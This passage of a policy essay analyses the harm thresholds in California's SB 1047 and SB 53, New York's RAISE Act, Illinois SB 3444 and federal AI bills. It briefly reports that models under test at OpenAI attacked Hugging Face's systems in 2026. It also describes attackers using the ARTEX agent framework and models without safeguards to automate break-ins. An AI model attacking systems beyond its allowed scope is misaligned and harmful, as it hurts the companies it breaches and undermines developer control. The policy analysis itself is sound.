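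The protection has limits. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School sued the maker of the rifle under an exception for illegal marketing, and settled for $73 million in 2022. Gun makers also need a federal license, so an AI developer that wanted the same treatment would have to accept one too, which is more than SB 1047 or SB 53 required.

Congress gave vaccine makers legal protection in 1986, when lawsuits were driving companies out of the market. In return, it set up a fund for injured patients, paid for by a tax on each dose. Ramakrishnan cites vaccines as an example of how liability can suppress a very useful product, which is a fair warning for AI.

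Software companies have no such statute. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post but doesn't protect software in general. Software companies have mostly avoided liability by using contracts and because courts have been reluctant to treat their programs as products. Attempts to write general liability laws for them have mostly failed. Software makers are therefore treated more lightly than most manufacturers, and Y Combinator could reasonably say that SB 1047 departed from that treatment. But lawmakers tolerated light rules for software partly because most of it could do only limited damage, such as losing a customer's files, and couldn't help anyone kill fifty people.

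Congress passed the gun and vaccine laws because ordinary law could have held those companies liable. If AI developers were treated like most manufacturers, they would therefore be liable for some foreseeable misuse. Giving them the special protection that gun makers have would need a separate justification.

### Can a developer foresee or control misuse?

Ng's argument depends most on whether developers are as powerless as motor makers. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* called the bill's standard "unreasonable and impractical" because AI has so many uses. Ramakrishnan agrees that foresight is harder for general-purpose models. The developer of a model that can do almost any office task has to think about thousands of kinds of misuse, compared with a few for a system that only reads X-rays.

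The laws require much less foresight than that, because they list the harms. Encode, a co-sponsor of both California bills, made this point in defense of New York's RAISE Act, noting that companies assess the risks of cars, drugs and planes without identifying every danger. AI companies had also predicted some of the listed harms. Encode quoted a February 2025 review in which OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A developer that had said this would struggle to convince a court that it couldn't have foreseen a biological attack.

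Foresight alone doesn't distinguish AI from motors, because a motor maker also knows that somebody will use motors to build a guided bomb. We don't blame the motor maker, since it can do nothing useful with that knowledge. The comparison therefore depends mainly on how much control each maker has over the use of its product.

Encode argued that the motor analogy fails because motors become dangerous only far downstream, while a model can write malicious code or help with a weapon by itself. That is true of some misuse but not all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose work Ng cites, use phishing as a counterexample in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email may only ask someone to open a link before a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not shown to the model. A model that refused to write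 such emails would have to refuse ordinary office emails too.

They make a similar argument about biology, where most of a terrorist's questions would be ones any student might ask. They conclude that developers can't build a model that is impossible to misuse, and that most defenses belong elsewhere, such as in email filters. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, accepts much of this but argues that some safety measures belong in the model.

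Partial control can justify a duty of care. *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), which Wiener sent to Representative Zoe Lofgren, described SB 1047's duty as testing for catastrophic capabilities and taking "reasonable steps" against any found. A developer can do that even if some users will get around its safeguards. Ng pointed out that people regularly trick well-defended models into giving harmful answers. This shows that the safeguards are imperfect, like the car immobilizers that thieves defeat, but not that they are useless.

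Developers that run models on their own servers have a further advantage over motor makers, because they can watch how customers use the model. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are skeptical of built-in safeguards, think that monitoring accounts for malicious use is much easier than building safety into the model. Developers can also choose their customers. In 2026 Anthropic gave a powerful model to selected organizations, including operators of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. OpenAI began letting users verify their identity to get access for high-risk cybersecurity work. Unlike motor makers, explosives dealers check their buyers in a similar way.

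The motor analogy fails for harm that a model causes before anyone outside the company can use it. In his Senate statement, Ng wrote that a system still being tested in a company's data center is technology, "essentially a piece of math", and becomes an application only when engineers build it into a product. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested at OpenAI. By Ng's definition, there was no application to regulate, even though the models had attacked another company's systems. Ng could argue that running the test was a use of the models, but that would make every developer a user, and a rule that covers only uses would still cover developers.

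Ng's analogy works best for openly published models. After publication, the developer is in much the same position as a company that has sold a motor, because anyone can train away the model's safeguards and the developer can't monitor the copies. Wiener accepted part of this point, telling Lofgren that a developer wouldn't have to be able to shut down a model once it had left the developer's possession. But the developer still decides whether to publish, and can test the model first, including by trying to remove the safeguards itself.

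## Does the figure measure the loss, or what the model can do?

A supporter of these laws can accept that half-billion-dollar losses are fairly ordinary and still defend the threshold. On this view, the figure measures how dangerous a model is, and an actual loss of that size is only a sign of what the model could do next.

In a 2024 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, Scott Alexander supported SB 1047 and read its $500 million figure as part of a test. Companies would check whether a model could do that much damage and, if it could, show that they had trained it not to. A reader objected in the comments that a $500 million cyberattack wasn't such a grave risk, because NotPetya and two other hacks had already cost more. Alexander agreed that one such attack wasn't especially terrible, but he thought an AI able to carry it out probably was, because someone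 could ask it to do another.

### Why a second attack is easier than a second crash

A model used in an attack still has the same abilities afterward. Its developer can run thousands of copies at once, and if the developer has published the model, so can anyone with enough computers. The Carrollton crash, by contrast, happened because a drunk driver going the wrong way on an interstate hit a bus, and nobody could reuse those circumstances to cause another crash.

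Some accidents do repeat, so the contrast isn't perfect. A faulty flight-control system contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded every 737 Max. They treated the crashes as evidence about the aircraft, as Alexander wanted lawmakers to treat a large cyberattack as evidence about what the model can do.

A gang of human hackers that has done $500 million of damage also keeps its skills and can attack again, and no law treats its members as a special class of hazard. But a model can be copied in minutes, whereas it takes years to train another skilled hacker.

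### Two illustrations

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a model can carry out a cyberattack that costs $500 million, and twenty people each use it once:

20 × $500 million = $10 billion

Alexander's argument assumes that the twentieth attack works as well as the first. If victims learn quickly and each attack does half as much damage as the one before, the total never reaches $1 billion. If each does 90% as much, twenty attacks cost about $4.4 billion. The argument therefore depends on how fast defenders respond as well as on what the model can do.

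The other illustration concerns the size of a single attack. Suppose that losses above $1 billion follow a power law, a pattern in which very large events are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would suggest. The chance that such a loss exceeds some larger amount x is then

($1 billion ÷ x)ᵃ

where a describes how quickly losses become rarer as they get bigger. For $10 billion, the chance is 10⁻ᵃ.

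| Value of a | Chance that a loss above $1 billion exceeds $10 billion | Chance that it exceeds $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 20% | About 4% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% |

The lowest value, an estimated exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1, comes from real data on how many people's personal records each data breach exposed (Maillart and Sornette, *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, 2008). The exponent was the same for different types and sizes of organization. Dollar losses may behave differently. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), a paper on insurance, examines whether a power law is plausible for them. It cites an estimate that the attack on CDK, which supplies software to car dealers, cost $1.02 billion.

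If a is 0.7, one in five attacks that reach a billion dollars in losses would also reach ten billion, and a legislature would have good reason to act at the lower figure. If a is 2, nearly all of them would stay within a few billion dollars, and the complaint that the threshold is too low would be stronger.

An exponent below one also makes frequency matter more. Maillart and Sornette found that the total number of exposed records grew faster than linearly over time, because a longer period gives more chances for an enormous breach. With their exponent, twice as many breaches would expose about 2.7 times as many records. If dollar losses worked the same way, a tool that only doubled the number of attacks would more than double the damage.

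A power law describes a large collection of incidents and is weak evidence of what any one model can do. A model that can empty a badly protected payment system may be unable to disrupt a power grid.

### How the laws use the number

Alexander's reading fit the bill as it then stood, since SB 1047 was still based on a model's "hazardous capability" and did not require a loss to occur first. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (20 May 2024), Senator Wiener told developers that they would be "in the clear" if their tests found no extremely hazardous capabilities.

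SB 53 uses its thresholds of fifty people and $1 billion in two ways. A large developer must explain how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and there the thresholds describe what the model could do. When a developer has to decide whether to report harm from a catastrophic risk, they probably apply to the harm that occurred.

But the enacted law leaves out much of Alexander's point, because the harm must arise from a single incident. In the first illustration, twenty attacks together do $10 billion of damage, but none reaches the threshold. The broader July 2025 wording might have let the state add up the damage from one gang's attacks, though probably not from attacks by twenty people acting separately.

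The gap is smaller than it looks because real attacks vary in size. Suppose each of the twenty attacks costs at least $500 million, and their sizes are independent and follow a power law with a = 2. Each attack then has a 25% chance of exceeding $1 billion, and there is a more than 99% chance that at least one will. A developer that knew its model could repeatedly do $500 million of damage could hardly deny a material risk of a billion-dollar attack.

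### Comparing models with what came before

The ease of repeating attacks is a reason to regulate models only if attackers couldn't repeat them as easily without a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) advises lawmakers to focus on this marginal risk by asking whether the dangers of these models exceed the "previous levels of risks" from older tools, such as search engines. Newsom convened the working group that published the report after his veto, and it was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley.

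Wiener had claimed the same aim for SB 1047. He contrasted asking an AI how to make a bomb, a question a search engine can answer, with using an AI to design a novel biological weapon and plan its release.

In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the working group's test and presented SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk as a way to apply it. The committee argued that a large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, but that a frontier model can write malicious software and find the flaws to exploit.

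The committee's evidence was uneven. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and to get detailed protocols for making them, but nobody tested whether a novice could follow the protocols. The committee also cited a modified drug-design system that generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours. That system was too specialized to count as a frontier model, so SB 53 wouldn't cover it.

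The committee's argument supports the harm pathways better than the dollar figures, because it gives no reason to prefer $1 billion to $100 million or $10 billion. Total loss is also a poor measure of marginal risk, which is the difference between the outcomes with and without the model. An attack might cause $1.5 billion in damage with older tools and $1.6 billion with a model's help. The loss would be well above the threshold, although the model added only $100 million. A court might find that the model's contribution wasn't material, but the dollar figure wouldn't help it decide.

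SB 53 also sets an unusual baseline for its exclusion of information that is already public. A developer can use the exclusion only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. This stops companies from lowering the standard together by each citing the last one's release. It also makes the law depart from true marginal risk. Once a freely available model gives some kind of help, a second model that gives the same help adds very little danger, but its developer still can't use the exclusion.

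### One hacking tool, many users

By late 2026, there was evidence about whether attackers reuse AI's abilities. In July a developer published ARTEX, a free tool meant for testing an organization's defenses with its permission. A user connects ARTEX to a language model and types a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in.

Attackers were using ARTEX by August. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists targets in ten sectors, including energy, healthcare and government. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The bureau found that people with minimal technical skill could attack several organizations at once.

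The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people kept sharing copies and modified versions. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of these belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count doesn't measure the number of attackers, but it shows how little a developer can achieve by withdrawing a tool that other people have copied.

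*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found groups linked to China that used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models. The groups then used the stolen access to run the agents that searched for more credentials.

On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described the ARTEX tool as part of a broader shift toward largely automated attacks. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the federal cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal, state and local bodies and on critical infrastructure.

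So attackers do reuse these abilities on a large scale, but the known attacks were far smaller than Alexander's example. The FBI's two notable cases are the theft of personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a software company. According to the version of the alert in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the ConnectWise attack led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 connected organizations. The bureau gives no dollar figure for either case. Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that officials hadn't linked any of the large technology outages in a string that November to ARTEX or to AI. Nobody is known to have carried out even one $500 million attack with these tools.

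The attackers also mostly chose models that may lie outside these laws. ARTEX works with leading American models, but the FBI found that attackers preferred DeepSeek's Flash models because they were capable and cheap and had no observable safeguards against hacking presented as a security test. Such cheap models may well have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The preference is also some evidence that safeguards work, since the attackers chose models that wouldn't refuse. According to ThreatRoundup, people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, so even a very costly attack might not meet SB 53's condition that no human was meaningfully overseeing the model.

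### Is it a new risk or more of an old one?

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues designed a fuller, six-step way to assess the marginal risk of openly published models. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) summarizes the steps, and the table applies them to the attacks of 2026.

| Step | Automated break-ins in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | AI agents carry out most of a break-in |
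| Assess the risk without the models | Criminals and states already exploited the same weaknesses |
| Assess the defenses without the models | Ordinary security practice, where organizations follow it |
| Look for evidence of added risk | Faster and cheaper attacks by less skilled people; no new weaknesses |
| Ask how easily people can defend against it | Fairly easily for now, because the tools are noisy and the weaknesses familiar |
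| State the uncertainties | No public count of attacks or total losses; later tools may be stealthier |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supplied much of this evidence. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC saw AI-driven attacks increase from September. But the NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses were new and that attackers could typically already get everything the agents' tools gave them.

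These attacks probably count as marginal risk if the term covers any increase in total harm, but not if a model must make a new kind of attack possible. The broader meaning fits the working group's test better, because the test refers to "levels" of risk, and a society used to a hundred break-ins a month isn't used to a thousand. It also fits Alexander's argument, which is about the same attack happening again.

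### Insecure software, defenders and luck

Some software is so insecure that breaking into it takes little skill. In another online discussion of SB 1047 in 2024, a critic argued that any reasonably competent coding model could therefore cause more than $500 million of damage. The bill might then discourage companies from publishing useful models that posed no extreme danger, and the critic thought the owners of insecure software should fix it instead.

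The NCSC's findings support the factual part of this argument. The agency said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. A dollar figure therefore partly measures the victims' carelessness, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats it as a measure of capability. The same model could fall on either side of the threshold depending on how many companies had installed their updates.

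It's a weaker reason to have no duty at all. A patient whose hospital loses its computers didn't choose the hospital's software. And since SB 53 doesn't forbid releasing a model, a developer wrongly caught by the threshold would mainly have extra planning and paperwork.

A model that can find software flaws for a thief can also find them for the company that wrote the software. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The laws' thresholds count the damage from an attack but not the attacks that the model helped to prevent, so they can make a model look more dangerous than it is on balance.

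Attackers may still have the advantage for a while. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, warned that automated defenses weren't yet mature enough to rely on. Companies also have to install the fixes, and an attacker needs to find only one company that hasn't.

Luck also weakens the repeatability argument. A single forgotten password might turn a mediocre attack into a $500 million disaster, and that wouldn't tell us much about the next attempt. If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding each time, twenty attempts would produce one success on average. But low odds protect us less from software than from people. The NCSC found that these tools are cheap to run and search exhaustively, and an attacker who can afford 400 attempts should expect twenty successes. Most of those successes would probably cost the victims much less than $500 million, since a very large loss takes luck too.

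### Could the law name the capability instead?

If lawmakers care about what a model can do, they could describe the ability instead of setting a dollar figure. Testers can already measure some abilities directly. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a practice network called Zero Energy. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the testers hadn't planted a flaw for the models to find. A law could require precautions for any model that passed such a test, without anyone having to estimate a loss.

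California's drafters tried something like this in the August 2025 draft of SB 53, but its list of "dangerous capabilities" was too broad to single out dangerous hacking models. A named test would be more precise than that list, but it would go out of date as models improved. Within a few years most new models might pass Zero Energy, and the law would no longer distinguish the dangerous ones.

A loss figure avoids this problem because a billion dollars of damage is a serious harm whatever the technology, but no laboratory can test for that much damage. Under SB 53, the legislature therefore chooses the size of the harm, and each large developer chooses the tests and capability thresholds. This leaves the company that wants to release a model to judge whether a model that can break into a practice network could do a billion dollars of damage outside it.

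## Did industry accept the same figures when the duty attached to them changed?

Two leading developers accepted similar thresholds when the duty attached to them changed. In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53, although its casualty threshold was lower than that of a New York bill the company had criticized the same year. In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that used a threshold of 100 casualties or $1 billion to limit developers' liability. The main trade groups kept opposing SB 53, but not because of its figures.

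### Lighter duties and a lower casualty figure

Amendments in August 2024 had already softened SB 1047. They replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care", removed the perjury clause, and dropped a planned new agency. They also barred the attorney general from seeking penalties unless a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

The change to penalties met part of Anthropic's July request that legislators stop prescribing precautions in advance and concentrate on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". A commenter on the online forum LessWrong found Anthropic's sentence "particularly concerning".

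SB 53 required much less of developers from the start, and legislators reduced its requirements further over the summer of 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes they made to address opponents' concerns. They removed the planned audits, cut the maximum penalty to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also took whistleblower protection away from contractors, including outside testers.

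The casualty threshold became stricter over the same summer, falling from 100 people to 50. If the industry had objected to the figure itself, this change should have caused an argument.

The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act had a higher casualty threshold than SB 53 but much heavier duties and fines. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected to the multimillion-dollar fines, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the unclear definition of an incident. He wanted state bills to stick to transparency.

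SB 53 mostly changed the duty attached to the figures, and Anthropic supported it. In a letter the committee quotes, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Anthropic mentioned mass casualties and "substantial monetary damages" in the letter but didn't comment on the bill's threshold for either.

The disclosure law Anthropic supported would require little change from it, because it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models. The law would also stop competitors from cutting back on their own disclosures. Anthropic's support is therefore good evidence that it could accept the figures in a disclosure law, but weaker evidence that it thought they were right.

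Anthropic did comment on a different number, the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. When it publicly endorsed SB 53, it called that threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's later proposal for federal law, would lower the threshold to 10^25. The company was therefore willing to ask for a tenfold change, but one that would have brought more models under the law.

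### What the trade groups still wanted

The Assembly committee's long extracts from the September 2025 letter by CalChamber, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet contain no complaint about the casualty or damage figures. The groups objected first to the $500 million revenue threshold. They argued that a small company could build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that the bill failed to address the "very real risks posed by small but malicious models". A year earlier CalChamber had called such threats speculative. The argument might have been partly tactical, since extending the bill to small companies would also have created more opponents. But the groups couldn't easily make that argument while maintaining that the risks were imaginary.

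They also feared that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries of internal risks that large developers would send to the state. They thought California's existing whistleblower laws were enough.

Their most specific complaint was about penalties. They wrote that a fine of up to $1 million for a "possible paperwork error" was excessive, and that companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could punish it. They also asked for more flexibility in the 15-day reporting deadline because a company might not know all the facts by then. These are ordinary complaints about regulation, and a higher casualty or damage figure would not have resolved any of them.

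### The Illinois bill that used the figure as a shield

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes OpenAI's support as a notable shift because the company had mostly fought restrictive bills until then.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) defines a critical harm much as New York's 2025 act did. It uses the same figures (100 casualties or $1 billion) and the same two pathways to harm (weapons of mass destruction and unsupervised criminal conduct).

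In New York, developers had to guard against such harms. In Illinois, they would not have been liable for them if they had:

- not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- published a safety plan and followed it before releasing the model;
- published a report on the model's risks when they released it.

Developers had several alternatives to the publishing conditions. A developer with a similar safety plan could qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements for AI models, or by letting a federal agency test its models under an agreement that met certain conditions. It could also skip both the plan and the report for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated. Under another clause, a developer counted as complying if it followed a substantially similar law in another state. A company that followed SB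 53 might therefore have gained protection from lawsuits in Illinois by doing what California already required.

Under SB 1047, a developer that failed to take reasonable care could have faced penalties. SB 3444 would have excused the same negligence if the harm was large enough and the developer had published its documents.

This creates a strange incentive around the threshold. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent sabotages a water treatment plant because its developer carelessly skipped a test. If 90 people are seriously injured, they can sue the developer for negligence, but if 110 are, the developer owes them nothing as long as it met the bill's conditions and wasn't reckless.

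One argument for limiting liability for very large losses is that a single accident could bankrupt a company that makes a useful product. But SB 3444 had no compensation fund like the one that accompanies vaccine makers' liability protection, so victims would have had to bear the loss themselves or recover it from someone else.

The definition in Illinois's SB 3444 also covered more accidents than the one in California's SB 53. It included crimes that require only negligence, and the harm didn't have to come from a single incident. A driverless bus crash with 100 casualties could have qualified if the driving was criminally negligent, and so could a $1.2 billion fraud spread over six months. The complaint about treating accidents as catastrophes therefore fits SB 3444 better than SB 53, but the broad definition in SB 3444 would have helped developers.

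WIRED first reported OpenAI's support for the bill. According to AI Directory's summary of the WIRED article, OpenAI said the bill focused on the biggest risks and could reduce the patchwork of state rules. A critic from the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, told WIRED that polling in Illinois had found strong opposition to exempting AI companies from liability. He thought the bill had a slim chance of passing.

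Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Fortune (2026) that transparency laws shouldn't provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". "All" was an exaggeration, because the shield would not have covered reckless developers or harms below the threshold. But he was right that requiring a published plan asks little of a developer in exchange for protection against negligence claims over a mass-casualty attack.

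The bill never reached a final vote in the Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page lists its last action as a return to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026.

Illinois passed a different AI safety bill, SB 315, the same month. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the bill's duties closely follow those in California and New York, except that large developers must also hire an outside auditor every year. The audits begin in 2028, and private citizens can't sue under the law.

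The two companies disagreed about the shield, but both accepted audits, which California's legislators had removed a year earlier to satisfy opponents. The dispute is now about how often outsiders should check the models. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations every four months.

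### The same figures in Congress

Anthropic used California's figures when it drafted a federal bill. The draft would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

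Blocking a model is much more severe than requiring a company to publish a plan, so the draft made blocking difficult. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

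The main rival is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill also sets its threshold at harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, through pathways similar to those in California's law.

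The duties are far heavier than in SB 53. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also face assessments by government-licensed organizations. The assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026) lists a maximum civil penalty of $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes.

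FRONTIER also sets a lower harm threshold than SB 53 for reporting incidents. It counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified. The bill would let officials raise its computing and revenue thresholds by regulation, partly to account for inflation, but it gives them no similar power over the $1 billion damage figure.

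| Measure | Threshold | Main consequence | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Mass casualties or $500 million | Duty of reasonable care | OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic thought its benefits likely outweighed its costs |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | 100 people or $1 billion | No release at unreasonable risk | Anthropic criticized it |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Anthropic supported it |
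| SB 3444 | 100 people or $1 billion | Protection from liability, on conditions | OpenAI supported it; Anthropic opposed it |
| Anthropic's federal draft | More than 50 people or $1 billion | A court may block the model | Anthropic proposed it |

After Politico published Anthropic's draft in October, safety advocates attacked it because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Some also criticized the threshold as too high.

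Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had taken the threshold directly from California law. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he added that it didn't absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other powers. He thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that the national standard would be as strong as possible.

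The critics' complaint makes sense for a law that lets officials block models. Officials couldn't block a model if they could show only that it might seriously injure forty people, however likely the injuries were. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, argued that the Hugging Face attack had given the critics a real example, whereas earlier debates about lower thresholds had relied on imagined cases.

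### What a tenfold increase would have changed

None of the opponents' 2024 letters proposed a higher figure, nor did the extracts from the September 2025 letter. Mowshowitz writes that industry wants higher thresholds and people worried about AI want lower ones. That may be true of private negotiations, but the companies publicly asked for other things.

If legislators had multiplied SB 53's thresholds by ten, to 500 people and $10 billion, they would have almost completely answered the complaint about ordinary accidents. The Philadelphia refinery fire would have reached less than a tenth of the new dollar threshold, and even the 2001 airliner crash in New York, which killed 265 people, would have fallen well short of the casualty threshold.

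But most of SB 53's burden would have stayed the same. The law selects companies by computing power and revenue, so the same developers would have had to publish plans and reports, and they would have faced the same fines. Their work on biological weapons would hardly have changed either, because a pathogen that spreads easily enough to threaten 50 people may well threaten 500.

The increase would have mattered more for cyberattacks. If losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1, a tenth of the attacks that cause more than $1 billion in losses also cause more than $10 billion. A developer that put the chance of a billion-dollar attack at 1 in 1,000 would then put the chance of a ten-billion-dollar attack at 1 in 10,000. It might decide that the smaller chance was not material and test its models less thoroughly.

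Raising the thresholds tenfold would not have resolved CalChamber's main complaint about SB 1047, because developers would still have been responsible for harm that other people did with their models. The same increase would have hurt developers under SB 3444, because their protection would have started only at 1,000 casualties or $10 billion, leaving careless companies liable for anything below that.

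### Was the quarrel about liability?

The companies' conduct suggests that the duties mattered much more to them than the figures. Anthropic criticized a bill with a threshold of 100 people and heavy fines, then supported one with a threshold of 50 and light fines. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and later backed a bill that defined harm similarly but reduced the company's liability.

Opponents complained openly about liability in 2024 and barely mentioned the figure. They had no need to object to the figure in place of liability, so it would go too far to conclude that their objection to the figure had always really been about liability.

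Alternatively, the figure may be acceptable for disclosure but wrong for liability. This position is reasonable because a threshold set too low in a disclosure law makes a company write some unnecessary pages, while the same mistake in a liability law could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone could therefore accept a threshold of fifty casualties in SB 53 and reject the same number in a law that made developers pay.

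Anthropic's 2024 proposal is the best evidence against attributing this view to the industry as a whole. It would have held companies responsible for actual catastrophes without raising SB 1047's damage threshold, which was half of SB 53's. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is weaker evidence, because a low threshold in that bill gave developers more protection. But that support is hard to reconcile with the accident objection. If losses of this size are ordinary accidents, ordinary negligence law should apply to them, and SB 3444 would have set that law aside.

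The companies may also have changed their minds about the danger. AI models became far more capable between 2024 and 2026, and a developer that came to expect serious attacks would have had more reason to accept rules about them, whatever the threshold.

Lobbyists might also have disliked the casualty figure but not challenged it, because few people want to tell a legislature that fifty deaths aren't a catastrophe. That reluctance can't explain why they didn't challenge the damage figure. CalChamber and its allies called a $1 million fine excessive in September 2025, but they didn't ask legislators to raise the $1 billion damage threshold.
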